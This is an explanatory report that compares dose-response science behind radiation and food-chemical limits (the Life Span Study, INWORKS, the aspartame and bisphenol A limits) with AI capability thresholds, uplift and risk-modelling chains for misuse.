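# Do AI threat models have anything like the dose-response science behind hazard limits?

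## How a hazard limit is derived, and what an AI capability threshold is

A hazard limit is the largest amount of a harmful thing that a regulator allows people to receive, such as a yearly radiation dose for a hospital worker or a daily amount of a sweetener per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists and epidemiologists find out how harm changes as exposure rises, and officials then set the limit. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have been setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. One such threshold might be the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risks.

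Anyone who sets a limit needs some account of how the harm depends on the thing they are limiting. For radiation and chemicals, that account is a dose-response relationship, a quantitative description of how the size or frequency of a harm changes with the dose. It is much less clear whether AI has a counterpart. This section starts with the older limits, partly because setting them involves more judgement than a reader might expect from such precise numbers.

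### The four steps of risk assessment

In the 1970s, several US agencies reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies of the same chemicals, as the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts. A committee of the National Research council, part of the US National Academies, examined the problem and in 1983 published a report whose vocabulary regulators still use. The report's chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* divides risk assessment into four steps.

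Assessors first establish whether the agent can cause the disease at all, a step called hazard identification. Dose-response assessment relates the amount that people or animals receive to the share of them that fall ill. Exposure assessment determines how much of the agent people actually take in, which people, and for how long. In risk characterization, assessors combine the dose-response curve with the exposure figures to estimate how much illness to expect, and state how uncertain they are. They need the exposure figures as well as the curve because a weak poison in everyone's water can do more harm than a strong one in a single factory.

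None of this sets a limit. The committee separated that choice from risk assessment and called it risk management, in which an agency weighs health against cost, engineering and politics and has to make "value judgments on such issues as the acceptability of risk". According to the essay, mixing the two leads assessors to slant the science to suit a policy and officials to pass off a policy as science.

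### A worked example with four doses

Suppose a laboratory feeds an invented preservative to four groups of fifty rats for two years and then examines their livers.

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Rats with liver damage, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 250 | 15 |

The dose is the measured amount of the hazard each animal receives, and the response is the harm counted at that dose, here the number of damaged livers. Fifteen damaged livers against one is a clear effect, but two against one could easily be chance. So 50 mg is the highest dose at which the experiment shows no harm. Toxicologists call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level. The assessor can use it as the point of departure, the dose on the observed part of the curve from which to calculate downwards.

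The assessor then divides that dose by an uncertainty factor, which allows for what the data do not show. People may be more sensitive than rats, and some people are more sensitive than others. *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the usual factors as 10 for the difference between species and another 10 for differences among people, or 100 in all. Dividing by 100 gives 0.5 mg per kilogram per day, or 35 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. EPA calls such a figure a reference dose.

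The result depends heavily on the experiment's design. Had the laboratory skipped the 50 mg group, the point of departure would have been 10 mg and the reference dose 0.1, five times lower for the same chemical. With groups of ten rats, it might have missed a real effect. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) acknowledges both weaknesses and adds that the procedure ignores the shape of the dose-response curve. A newer method partly addresses these problems. The assessor fits a curve through all the groups, finds the dose that produces a chosen increase in harm, usually between 1 and 10 per cent, and uses the lower confidence limit on that dose as the point of departure.

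Dividing by a hundred makes sense if the body can cope with small amounts, so that harm starts only above some dose. For many carcinogens, EPA instead assumes that every dose carries some risk. The assessor then draws a straight line from the point of departure down to zero dose and zero harm, so that risk falls in proportion to dose. The same assumption about cancer risk from radiation is called the linear no-threshold model (LNT).

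Suppose the preservative caused tumours instead of liver damage, in the same numbers of rats, and the fitted curve gave a lower confidence limit of 80 mg for the dose that causes a 10 per cent increase. The straight line has a slope of 0.10 ÷ 80, or 0.00125 per milligram. At 0.5 mg, the dose that looked safe for liver damage, it implies about six extra cancers per 10,000 people (leaving aside the conversion from rats to humans). An agency that would accept only one in 100,000 would have to set its limit at 0.008 mg, about sixty times lower. The counts in the table are the same, so the gap comes from an assumption about the curve below the tested doses and a decision about acceptable risk.

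Experiments rarely show whether the assumption is right. According to the National Academies committee, the largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and could identify only the dose that raised tumours by 1 per cent, whereas regulators cared about risks as small as one in 100,000. Five different curves fitted one set of mouse data about equally well but diverged at the doses that mattered. Since goodness of fit could not show which curve was right, the committee advised considering biological plausibility too. But for ozone and carbon monoxide, there may be enough human data at everyday concentrations to make extrapolation unnecessary, according to EPA's *NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm*, though that is uncommon for other toxic air pollutants.

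A legal limit can differ from the reference dose. The 1993 paper calls the number an official chooses after considering statutes, benefits and feasibility the "regulatory dose", and one chemical may have several of these under different laws. The paper also warns against reading the reference dose, whose uncertainty spans perhaps a factor of ten, as a border between safe and unsafe.

### Terms for AI

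For AI, the work begins with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the aim as finding "plausible ways that harm will stem from powerful capabilities". For example, a threat model might describe how a small, untrained group could try to spread a known disease with a chatbot that helps them plan and corrects their mistakes. This is roughly equivalent to hazard identification, because it describes a route to harm but doesn't estimate how often anyone would complete it.

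A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The cheaper kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. For systems that work alone, evaluators often report a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The other kind is a trial that compares people using the AI system with people using only the tools they had before. The difference in how well they do is called uplift. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) judged such trials more comprehensive than benchmarks, but built their method on benchmarks because a trial is expensive and applies to one model, which is soon out of date.

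A system has no single uplift value, because uplift depends on who uses the system and for what. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), pictures each attacker on a ladder with some rungs already in place: money, a laboratory, training. AI may supply a missing rung for a well-equipped team and still leave a novice far from the top. The kind of task matters too, since someone can write a better laboratory protocol and still fail to grow anything. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to cover a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and the ability to go after richer or better defended victims.

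A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, regardless of what the system can do. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a threshold could limit the number of percentage points by which AI may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Aviation has had such limits for decades. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from safely continuing its flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

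Capability and risk thresholds can give different results for the same system. A highly capable model available only to a few vetted customers may exceed a capability threshold but not a risk threshold, and the reverse might be true of a mediocre model used by millions. Risk thresholds are better in principle, because risk is what society cares about, but they are harder to check. A developer can test a model's skill at biology before release but has no comparable test for the probability of an epidemic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for risk thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, which is a demanding standard for a probability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the lack of historical data and describes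 capability thresholds as the most commonly used type. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues consulted 166 experts, who generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating these risks were lacking.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use a threat model to work out what level of ability would push risk above that level, and in daily practice test for the ability. A food regulator works similarly, starting with a judgement about harm and ending with something a laboratory can measure. The approach depends heavily on how well the threat model links ability to risk.

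In toxicology, a threshold is the dose below which a substance does not harm the body, but in AI policy the word refers to a chosen point for taking action and does not imply that systems below it are harmless.

### The chain from ability to harm

The middle step can be drawn as a chain:

**test score → help to a real user → number of capable actors → attempts → successes → damage**

Murray and colleagues quantify the last four links by multiplying the number of actors by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They do this calculation with and without AI assistance, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Here is an invented case of criminals extorting small firms.

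| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Successes per year | 10 | 36 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $36 million |

The total more than triples, although no single input rises by more than 60 per cent. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each of the four inputs by a factor of two overestimates the total by a factor of sixteen.

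In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by dividing it into stages and multiplying the probabilities of getting through each one, given that the attacker has got through the earlier ones. If there are several ways through a stage, they use the probability that at least one works. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 20 to 80 per cent. The overall chance quadruples, but if it began at one in a million, it is still only four in a million. Further improvement in planning can then add little, so a better model barely raises the overall chance until it helps with another stage. Harm could therefore stay nearly flat as AI capability increases and then rise steeply, in which case a forecast that extended the flat part would be far too low.

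The response is easy to place at the far end of this chain, as harm measured in deaths or dollars lost. Successful attacks, or successful laboratory steps in a trial, would be earlier signs of it, much as EPA sometimes uses a "precursor" that comes before a disease.

Several quantities could serve as the dose. One is a test score, which anyone with access to the model can measure. But a score describes the system rather than what anyone receives from it, so it is closer to a substance's potency than to the amount swallowed. Measured uplift is closer to harm. It is the response in a trial of users, but it could also be the dose for society at large. A third candidate is how widely people use a system, which is the most like exposure in the 1983 scheme. Anterola and colleagues represent it with a multiplier called the exposure scalar. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can reach through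 its developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher where anyone may download the model and remove its safeguards. Perhaps the right dose is some combination of these. Toxicologists have had a similar argument over whether to count the amount an animal eats, the amount it absorbs, or the amount that reaches the liver.

Whichever candidate was chosen, two differences from chemistry would remain. A molecule stays the same, whereas a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is, as the *forever chemicals* essay points out. The people in the chain also react, with attackers switching targets and defenders patching their software, so a relation measured this year may not hold next year.

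Where data are missing, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists or forecasters. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty but no harder, and to estimate how likely an attacker using it would be to complete a particular step. After repeating this for about five levels of difficulty, they can join the answers into a line that plots probability against the model's ability. The line looks like a toxicologist's dose-response curve, but its points are expert opinions rather than counts from animal experiments.

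A link between a test score and the damage is measured if someone has observed the quantity itself, in AI systems, in human users or in past attacks. It is estimated by judgement if the figure comes from experts, forecasters or a modeller's own assumptions, and unknown if nobody has a figure they would defend. Which links are measured, which are estimated and which are unknown for biological attacks, cyberattacks and harm by autonomous systems?

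## Radiation: from atomic-bomb survivors to an annual dose limit

In the United States, nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material may not normally expose a member of the public to more than 1 millisievert (mSv) of radiation a year, beyond what that person receives from nature and medicine. Many other countries have the same limit. The limit is a good test case because the evidence behind it comes from people rather than rats, and researchers have been following some of those people since 1950.

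The gray (Gy) measures how much energy radiation deposits in each kilogram of the body. The sievert (Sv) adjusts that amount for the type of radiation, and the two are equal for X-rays and gamma rays. American regulators prefer the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert, so 1 mSv is 100 millirem. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) puts the average American's dose from all natural and artificial sources at about 6.2 mSv a year. A flight across the country adds about 0.035 mSv.

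### Limits before there was a curve

X-rays injured many of the doctors and technicians who first worked with them, often by burning their skin. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller visited several well-run X-ray installations in the United States, estimated how much radiation the staff received, and found nobody who seemed to be hurt. He proposed a "tolerance dose" that a worker could supposedly receive every month without injury, and set it at a hundredth of the dose that turns skin red.

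Reddening the skin took roughly 600 roentgens (an early unit, close to a rem for X-rays). A hundredth of that dose is 6 roentgens, which spread over a month is 0.2 a day. In 1934 an international committee recommended a limit of 0.2 roentgen a day, and an American committee chose 0.1.

Neither committee had a dose-response relationship for cancer. They relied on a visible injury that does have a threshold, a small number of apparently healthy workers, and a round fraction chosen as a safety margin. The healthy workers were weak evidence, since most tumours caused by radiation take a decade or more to appear. Later committees repeatedly lowered the limit.

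| Date | Recommended limit for workers | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.1 roentgen a day (US) or 0.2 (international) | 300 to 600 mSv |
| About 1950 | 0.3 rem a week | 150 mSv |
| Late 1950s | 5 rem a year on average | 50 mSv |
| 1990 | 2 rem a year, averaged over five years (international) | 20 mSv |

The tolerance dose of 0.1 roentgen a day would have protected a worker's skin well enough, but at the slope regulators use now (derived below), ten years at that dose would add about 15 percentage points to the worker's risk of dying of cancer.

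Committees lowered the dose limits in the 1950s partly because they worried about damage that parents might pass on to their children, and they relied little on any measured curve for cancer in people. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that mutations rose in proportion to dose, with no safe level. After the war there were many more radiation workers, and fallout from weapons tests reached everyone. Researchers have since found no clear excess of inherited disease among the children of bomb survivors, so inherited damage now contributes very little to the official estimate of harm.

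The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule it proposed in 2026, that US limits before 1991 came from "implicit judgements on health effects". The 1991 limits were the first that the agency derived from explicit estimates of risk.

### The Life Span Study

Those estimates come mostly from the Life Span Study, so named because its researchers meant to follow everyone in it until death. Japan's 1950 census recorded who had been in Hiroshima or Nagasaki when the bombs fell in August 1945. Researchers at the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, whose work a Japanese-American foundation continues today, used the census answers to enrol about 94,000 people who had been in the cities and about 27,000 residents who had been away.

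None of the survivors had carried a dosimeter, so physicists reconstructed the doses. Interviewers asked people where they had been, which way they had faced, and what had stood between them and the explosion. Physicists then calculated how much gamma and neutron radiation each bomb had released, and how much of it the air, the walls and the person's body had absorbed. To check the figures for shielding, American scientists built Japanese-style houses in the Nevada desert and irradiated them from a tower. To check the totals, they measured tiles and bricks from the two cities, which still held a trace of the gamma radiation that had struck them. About 87,000 survivors now have individual dose estimates. Physicists have overhauled the system several times, and in 1986 they sharply cut the assumed neutron dose for Hiroshima.

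The response is measured mostly by counting deaths. Researchers learn of nearly every death from Japan's family registers and get the cause from death certificates, and local registries have recorded new cancers since 1958. The researchers compare people who received different doses but are alike in city, sex and age. By the end of 1997, about 9,300 survivors with dose estimates had died of solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood and lymph. Statisticians attributed about 440 of those deaths to the bombs, though nobody can identify which ones.

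They arrive at such a figure by fitting an equation to the death rates:

death rate = baseline rate × (1 + β × dose)

Here β is the excess relative risk per gray. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS*, a summary of the main studies, gives a 2022 estimate of 0.44 for the survivors (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.54). People who received 1 gray therefore have a death rate from solid cancer about 44 per cent higher than similar people who received none. At 0.1 gray, the straight line gives an increase of 4.4 per cent.

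This interval is remarkably narrow for a hazard in humans, but it comes from an unusual population. The survivors received their doses almost instantly. People who lived through the blast and its aftermath may have been hardier than average, and the army had already taken many healthy young men out of the cities. The study also missed anyone who died before 1950.

### From a slope to 1 millisievert

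The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations many governments follow, turns these findings into a single risk per sievert. It applies the survivors' excess risks, organ by organ, to ordinary cancer rates in several Asian and Western populations, and averages over both sexes and all ages. For most cancers it then halves the result when the dose is small or arrives slowly, because cells may have time to repair the damage. This step rests on laboratory evidence and considerable judgement. After adjusting for how deadly each cancer is, the ICRP estimates a risk of about 5 per cent per sievert. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same figure, written as 5 in 10,000 per rem.

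The rest is arithmetic. Someone who received the full public limit every year for 70 years would accumulate 70 mSv, or 0.07 Sv:

0.07 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.35%

About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers. Pappas reports the commission's own calculation that a lifetime at the limit would raise that risk to 20.35 per cent. That is 35 extra deaths among 10,000 people if all of them received the maximum from birth. Hardly anyone receives that much. An EPA study of radioactive air emissions from 412 facilities found that most exposed their neighbours to no more than a hundredth of the limit.

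The slope of a dose-response line cannot show that an added risk of 0.35 percentage points is acceptable and 3.5 is not. Even the lower figure is 350 times the one-in-100,000 risk in the earlier example of a carcinogenic preservative. The ICRP defended 1 mSv in 1990 partly by comparing it with natural radiation, which, leaving aside radon gas, delivers about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that in some high-altitude places where people live without much concern. That argument is reasonable, but it is based on what people already tolerate.

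The worker limit shows even more clearly how much room is left for choice. In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aimed for a risk of death roughly equal to that in industries without radiation. Meanwhile the ICRP had raised its estimate of fatal cancer risk about fourfold since 1977, because of longer follow-up, revised bomb doses and different methods of projecting risk over a lifetime. It cut its recommended limit from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The NRC kept 50, citing its regulatory experience. Its limit is still two and a half times the international one, although neither body needed a different dose-response curve to arrive at its number.

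### A check on nuclear workers

Each survivor received a dose, large or small, in a single burst, whereas the limits govern small doses spread over years. Nuclear workers' exposure is a closer match. Since the 1940s they have worn badges that record it, so researchers don't have to work out where each person was standing, as they did for the survivors.

*Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reported on the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS). The study pooled records for 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, who were followed for about 35 years on average. This gave 10.7 million person-years (one person followed for one year), against 3.1 million for the atomic-bomb survivors. The average worker with a recorded exposure had accumulated about 21 milligrays (mGy). By the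 end of follow-up, 103,553 workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

Using the same kind of equation, they estimated that the death rate from solid cancer rises by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 27 to 77 per cent. At that slope, an average dose raises a worker's rate by only about 1 per cent, so radiation would account for roughly 300 of the 28,089 deaths.

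The comparison with the survivors casts some doubt on the ICRP's halving. If slow exposure did half as much harm as a sudden dose, the workers' slope should be well below the survivors'. The estimate for male survivors who were between 20 and 60 when the bombs fell was 32 per cent per sievert, so the workers' slope is, if anything, steeper. The intervals overlap, so some reduction is still possible. Without the halving, a lifetime at the public limit would add about 0.7 percentage points of risk rather than 0.35.

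Richardson and colleagues also repeated the calculation on workers' doses within narrower ranges.

| Cumulative dose included | Excess relative rate per gray (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| All doses | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.77) |
| 0 to 200 mGy | 0.97 (0.55 to 1.39) |
| 0 to 100 mGy | 1.12 (0.45 to 1.80) |
| 0 to 50 mGy | 1.38 (0.20 to 2.60) |
| 0 to 20 mGy | 1.30 (−1.33 to 4.06) |

The 70 mSv that a person could accumulate over a lifetime at the public limit falls inside the third row, so researchers have data on total doses of about this size, although the data come from workers, who were adults, mostly men, and fit enough to hold a job. In the last row, the interval runs from a protective effect to a slope several times steeper than the overall one, so the data are too limited to show whether doses in that range raise or lower risk.

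Smoking could produce a false slope if workers with higher doses also smoked more, and the researchers had no records of who smoked. Two indirect checks were fairly reassuring. Leaving out lung cancer barely changed the result (0.46 instead of 0.52), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low-dose radiation is not known to cause, showed little relation to dose.

Some of the other variation is harder to explain. The estimate was 0.20 for workers hired before 1958, with an interval that includes zero, and 1.22 for those hired from 1958 onwards. Early badges were less accurate, which may account for part of the gap. A study of workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, found a slope three or four times lower than in INWORKS. Richardson and colleagues could not say why, though many early Mayak workers had high and very uncertain doses. The slope at low doses could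 plausibly be off by a factor of two or three, but it is still more useful than what a toxicologist has when starting from rat data.

### Below the reach of counting

To observe the 0.35 percentage points directly, researchers would need two groups, identical except that one receives an extra 1 mSv a year for life. With a baseline of 20 per cent, chance alone makes the difference between two groups of N people vary with a standard error of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ N). The true difference must be about 2.8 times that error for researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. They would therefore need about 205,000 people in each group, followed from birth to death. For a tenth of the dose, they would need a hundred times as many, or about 20 million in each group.

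Large numbers do not remove bias, either. A slight difference between the groups in smoking, diet or medical care could produce a gap of the same size. In a passage quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the ICRP observes that cancer deaths among the bomb survivors are proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy, and that below this level chance and small biases increasingly obscure whatever effect there is. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* likewise describes the effects as well established above 100 mGy and the shape of the curve as unresolved below it.

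The linear no-threshold model (LNT) fills in the missing part of the curve by extending the straight line to zero. The true curve could instead reach zero risk at some small dose, called a threshold. It could dip below zero if a little radiation stimulates the body's defences, an idea called hormesis. It could also be steeper at low doses, and there is some sign of this in the INWORKS figures. In that case LNT would underestimate the risk.

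Critics of the model mostly argue from biology. Cells repair broken DNA, destroy themselves when the damage is too great, and may adapt to repeated small doses, so extrapolating in a straight line from high doses could exaggerate the harm at low ones. Defenders answer that a single track of radiation can cause damage that cells sometimes fail to repair. They argue that a true threshold would require perfect repair at low doses, which they see no reason to expect.

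About four in five of the bomb survivors with dose estimates received less than 100 mGy, but the people with high doses supply much of the statistical force. So Craig Little of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, was only partly right to complain that current standards rest on people who received very high doses, such as the survivors. He made the complaint at a public meeting in July 2025, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. INWORKS is a better answer to it than the survivors' doses are.

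The evidence for hormesis is weaker. One report suggested that residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town with a lot of radon, had unusually low cancer mortality. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* recounts that six years later, researchers grouped the residents by the radon level in their own houses and found no difference. In 2015, petitioners citing hormesis as one reason asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to abandon LNT and to raise the public limit a hundredfold to match a new worker limit of 100 mSv. The commission refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

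LNT is therefore a policy choice for the lowest doses, and regulators have said so for decades. In 1991 the commission acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted the straight line because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold.

### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

If every dose carries some risk, a dose below the limit is still worth reducing. This reasoning leads to a second rule, that exposures must be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. An operator who stays under the limit must keep reducing doses as long as the effort is reasonable. The ICRP first recommended something similar, "as low as practicable", in 1959.

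In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump called LNT "flawed". He instructed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits" (quoted by the law firm Pillsbury). Determinate limits would assume a dose below which the harm does not occur, as the limit for skin burns does. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026. The commission published its proposal on 15 July, and it would be the largest revision of the commission's radiation standards since 1991, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

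Despite what the president seemed to want, the commission kept the linear model because "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" exists. Determinate limits for cancer would require a known threshold, and the commission cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold could not be above 10 mSv, a fifth of a worker's annual limit. Even established thresholds are less certain than they seem. Specialists long thought cataracts had a clear threshold, but newer evidence suggests that it is lower or may not exist.

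ALARA fared worse. In 2021 the commission had defended it as a demand for reasonable measures only, but now it argued that the rule no longer had a stopping point, because inspectors and operators treated any available reduction as compulsory. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees, and told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost."

Under the proposal, operators would take set precautions as doses rise towards the limit. They would not have to reduce projected doses to the public that are below 0.25 mSv a year. Above that, they could weigh the cost of further protection against a standard value of $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The commission calculates the value by multiplying what society will pay to prevent a death by the risk of death per rem. At a risk of 5 in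 10,000 per rem, $5,200 implies roughly $10 million per death. The calculation therefore still assumes that risk rises in a straight line with dose, even though the proposal would remove the rule that people most associate with that assumption.

Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, says in ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing". The basic numbers are the same, but under the proposal operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases, and workers could exceed some annual limits if their totals over several years stayed within bounds. Doses may also rise within the legal limits. Plants now aim to keep the dose from their wastewater to 0.03 mSv a year or less, and the proposal would not require them to act until it reached 0.25. Amir Bahadori, who directs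 the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, doubts that doses will stay low without regulatory pressure. The commission expects industry practice to keep them far below the limits, and operators have their own reason to limit exposure, since work in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive.

Richardson objects to the worker limit, which the proposal leaves unchanged. Using the linear model, he estimates that a worker who actually received 50 mSv every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to their lifetime risk of cancer. The US workplace safety regulator regards one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the commission of yielding to political pressure even while it confirmed the science behind LNT.

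The commission also describes its risk estimates as probably cautious, which is hard to reconcile with the steeper slope in INWORKS than the one behind current limits. The commission's case against ALARA is stronger on cost and inconsistent enforcement, although the industry's expected savings of $9.53 million a year are small compared with the $30 billion that a single plant can cost.

The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment, and the commission must respond to significant comments before it issues a final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. In July, the commission expected to finish within months. It had apparently not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so ALARA still binds the operators it licenses.

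## Food chemicals: aspartame, bisphenol A and the hundredfold margin

The acceptable daily intake of a food additive is the amount, per kilogram of body weight, that a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Toxicologists mostly derive it from studies of rats and mice, because they rarely have data on people who took measured doses of an additive for decades, as they do for nuclear workers exposed to radiation. The sweetener aspartame is one of the simplest cases. The calculation is much harder for bisphenol A, which passes into food from packaging. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) compares the limits that European bodies have derived for the chemical since 2006 and finds that they differ by a factor of 250,000.

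### Aspartame: a limit from a dose that did no harm

A joint committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, known as JECFA, set the limit for aspartame in 1981. It relied on an experiment in which researchers fed rats the sweetener for 104 weeks. As JECFA (2023) explains, even the highest dose, 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, did no observable harm. That dose was therefore the no-observed-adverse-effect level, and the committee divided it by the usual uncertainty factor:

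4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 mg per kg per day

The limit for a 70 kg adult is therefore 2,800 mg of aspartame a day. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg, that is 9 to 14 cans, assuming no aspartame from anything else. For a 20 kg child, it is three or four cans. An adult would have to drink about a thousand cans a day to match the rats' dose per kilogram of body weight.

The rats showed no harm at any dose, so the experiment produced no rising dose-response curve, and the limit does not show where harm begins. If the researchers had stopped at 1,000 mg, the same arithmetic would have given a limit of 10 mg, or about three cans for the adult. JECFA can still defend 40 mg, because the rats ate far more than almost any person does.

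In July 2023 the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans, citing "limited evidence". JECFA reaffirmed the 40 mg limit on the same day, according to PAHO's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). *Aspartame* (2023), from Ireland's food safety authority, the FSAI, explains that IARC assessed how strong the evidence is that aspartame could cause cancer at all, while JECFA assessed the risk from the amounts people eat. A hundredfold margin would make little sense for a carcinogen whose risk was proportional to dose, however small the dose, as the linear no-threshold model assumes for radiation. By keeping the margin, JECFA in effect decided that the evidence did not justify treating aspartame that way.

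### Why a hundred?

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954 as a rule of thumb. Toxicologists have since subdivided its two factors of ten. An animal and a person who swallow the same dose may have different amounts of the chemical in their blood, and the same amount may affect them differently. The factor of ten for going from animals to people is therefore usually split into 4 for blood levels and 2.5 for effects.

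This lets assessors replace part of the default when they have measurements, and the replacements show how rough the default can be. For bisphenol A in mice, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) replaced the 4 with about 65. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) used other blood measurements, and its middle estimate works out to about 1.8. The hundredfold margin is therefore largely a convention about how careful to be when nobody has measured the differences. It is sensible, but no experiment showed that the right number was 100 rather than 50 or 300.

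### Benchmark doses

The benchmark dose method is the newer alternative to the no-observed-adverse-effect level, with a curve, *f*, fitted to all the dose groups. The assessor picks a benchmark response (BMR), which is the increase in the effect that counts as meaningful, and the benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose that produces it:

f(BMD) = f(0) × (1 + BMR)

For counts of sick animals, the method uses the share of otherwise healthy animals that fall ill, but the idea is the same. EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommends using the lower bound of the estimate as the point of departure, and the ratio of the upper to the lower bound as a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A small or noisy experiment gives a wide range and so a lower limit, whereas under the older method such an experiment could miss an effect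 and give a higher limit.

The experiment behind EFSA's 2023 limit for bisphenol A makes a convenient example. Luo and colleagues put the chemical in the drinking water of pregnant mice and continued until the pups were three weeks old. They then measured what share of certain immune cells in the pups' spleens were Th17 cells, which promote inflammation. Leist and colleagues give the approximate results for female pups as 1.2 per cent without bisphenol A, 2.1 per cent at 4.75 micrograms (µg) per kilogram per day, and 3.2 per cent at 47.5. A simple levelling-off curve passes through all three points, with the dose *d* in µg per kg:

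f(d) = 1.2 + 2.31 × d ÷ (7.46 + d)

| Increase chosen as the benchmark | Share of Th17 cells | Benchmark dose (µg per kg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.32% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 1.68% | 2 |
| 100% | 2.40% | 8 |

The choice of benchmark changes the result twentyfold, even with the same mouse data and the same curve. EFSA chose a benchmark of 40 per cent, based on how much the number of Th17 cells varies among healthy people. Its own modelling, which also allowed for statistical uncertainty, gave a lower bound of 0.53 µg.

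The method also requires data that show an effect, so it could not be used on the aspartame experiment, in which the highest dose was harmless. BfR left experiments of that kind out of its calculation for bisphenol A because nobody could tell at what dose, if any, the animals would have responded.

### How EFSA cut the limit for bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make polycarbonate, a hard clear plastic, and the epoxy linings of food cans. For a substance that gets into food from such materials, assessors call the limit a tolerable daily intake, but they calculate it much as they would for an additive. EFSA has calculated one for bisphenol A three times, and BfR once.

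| Assessment | Harm it was based on | Animal dose (µg per kg per day) | Limit (µg per kg per day) | Animal dose ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | Changed kidney weight in mice | 8,960 | 4 | 2,240 |
| EFSA, 2023 | More Th17 cells in mice | 0.53 | 0.0002 | 2,650 |
| BfR, 2023 | Lower sperm count in rats | 26 | 0.2 | 130 |

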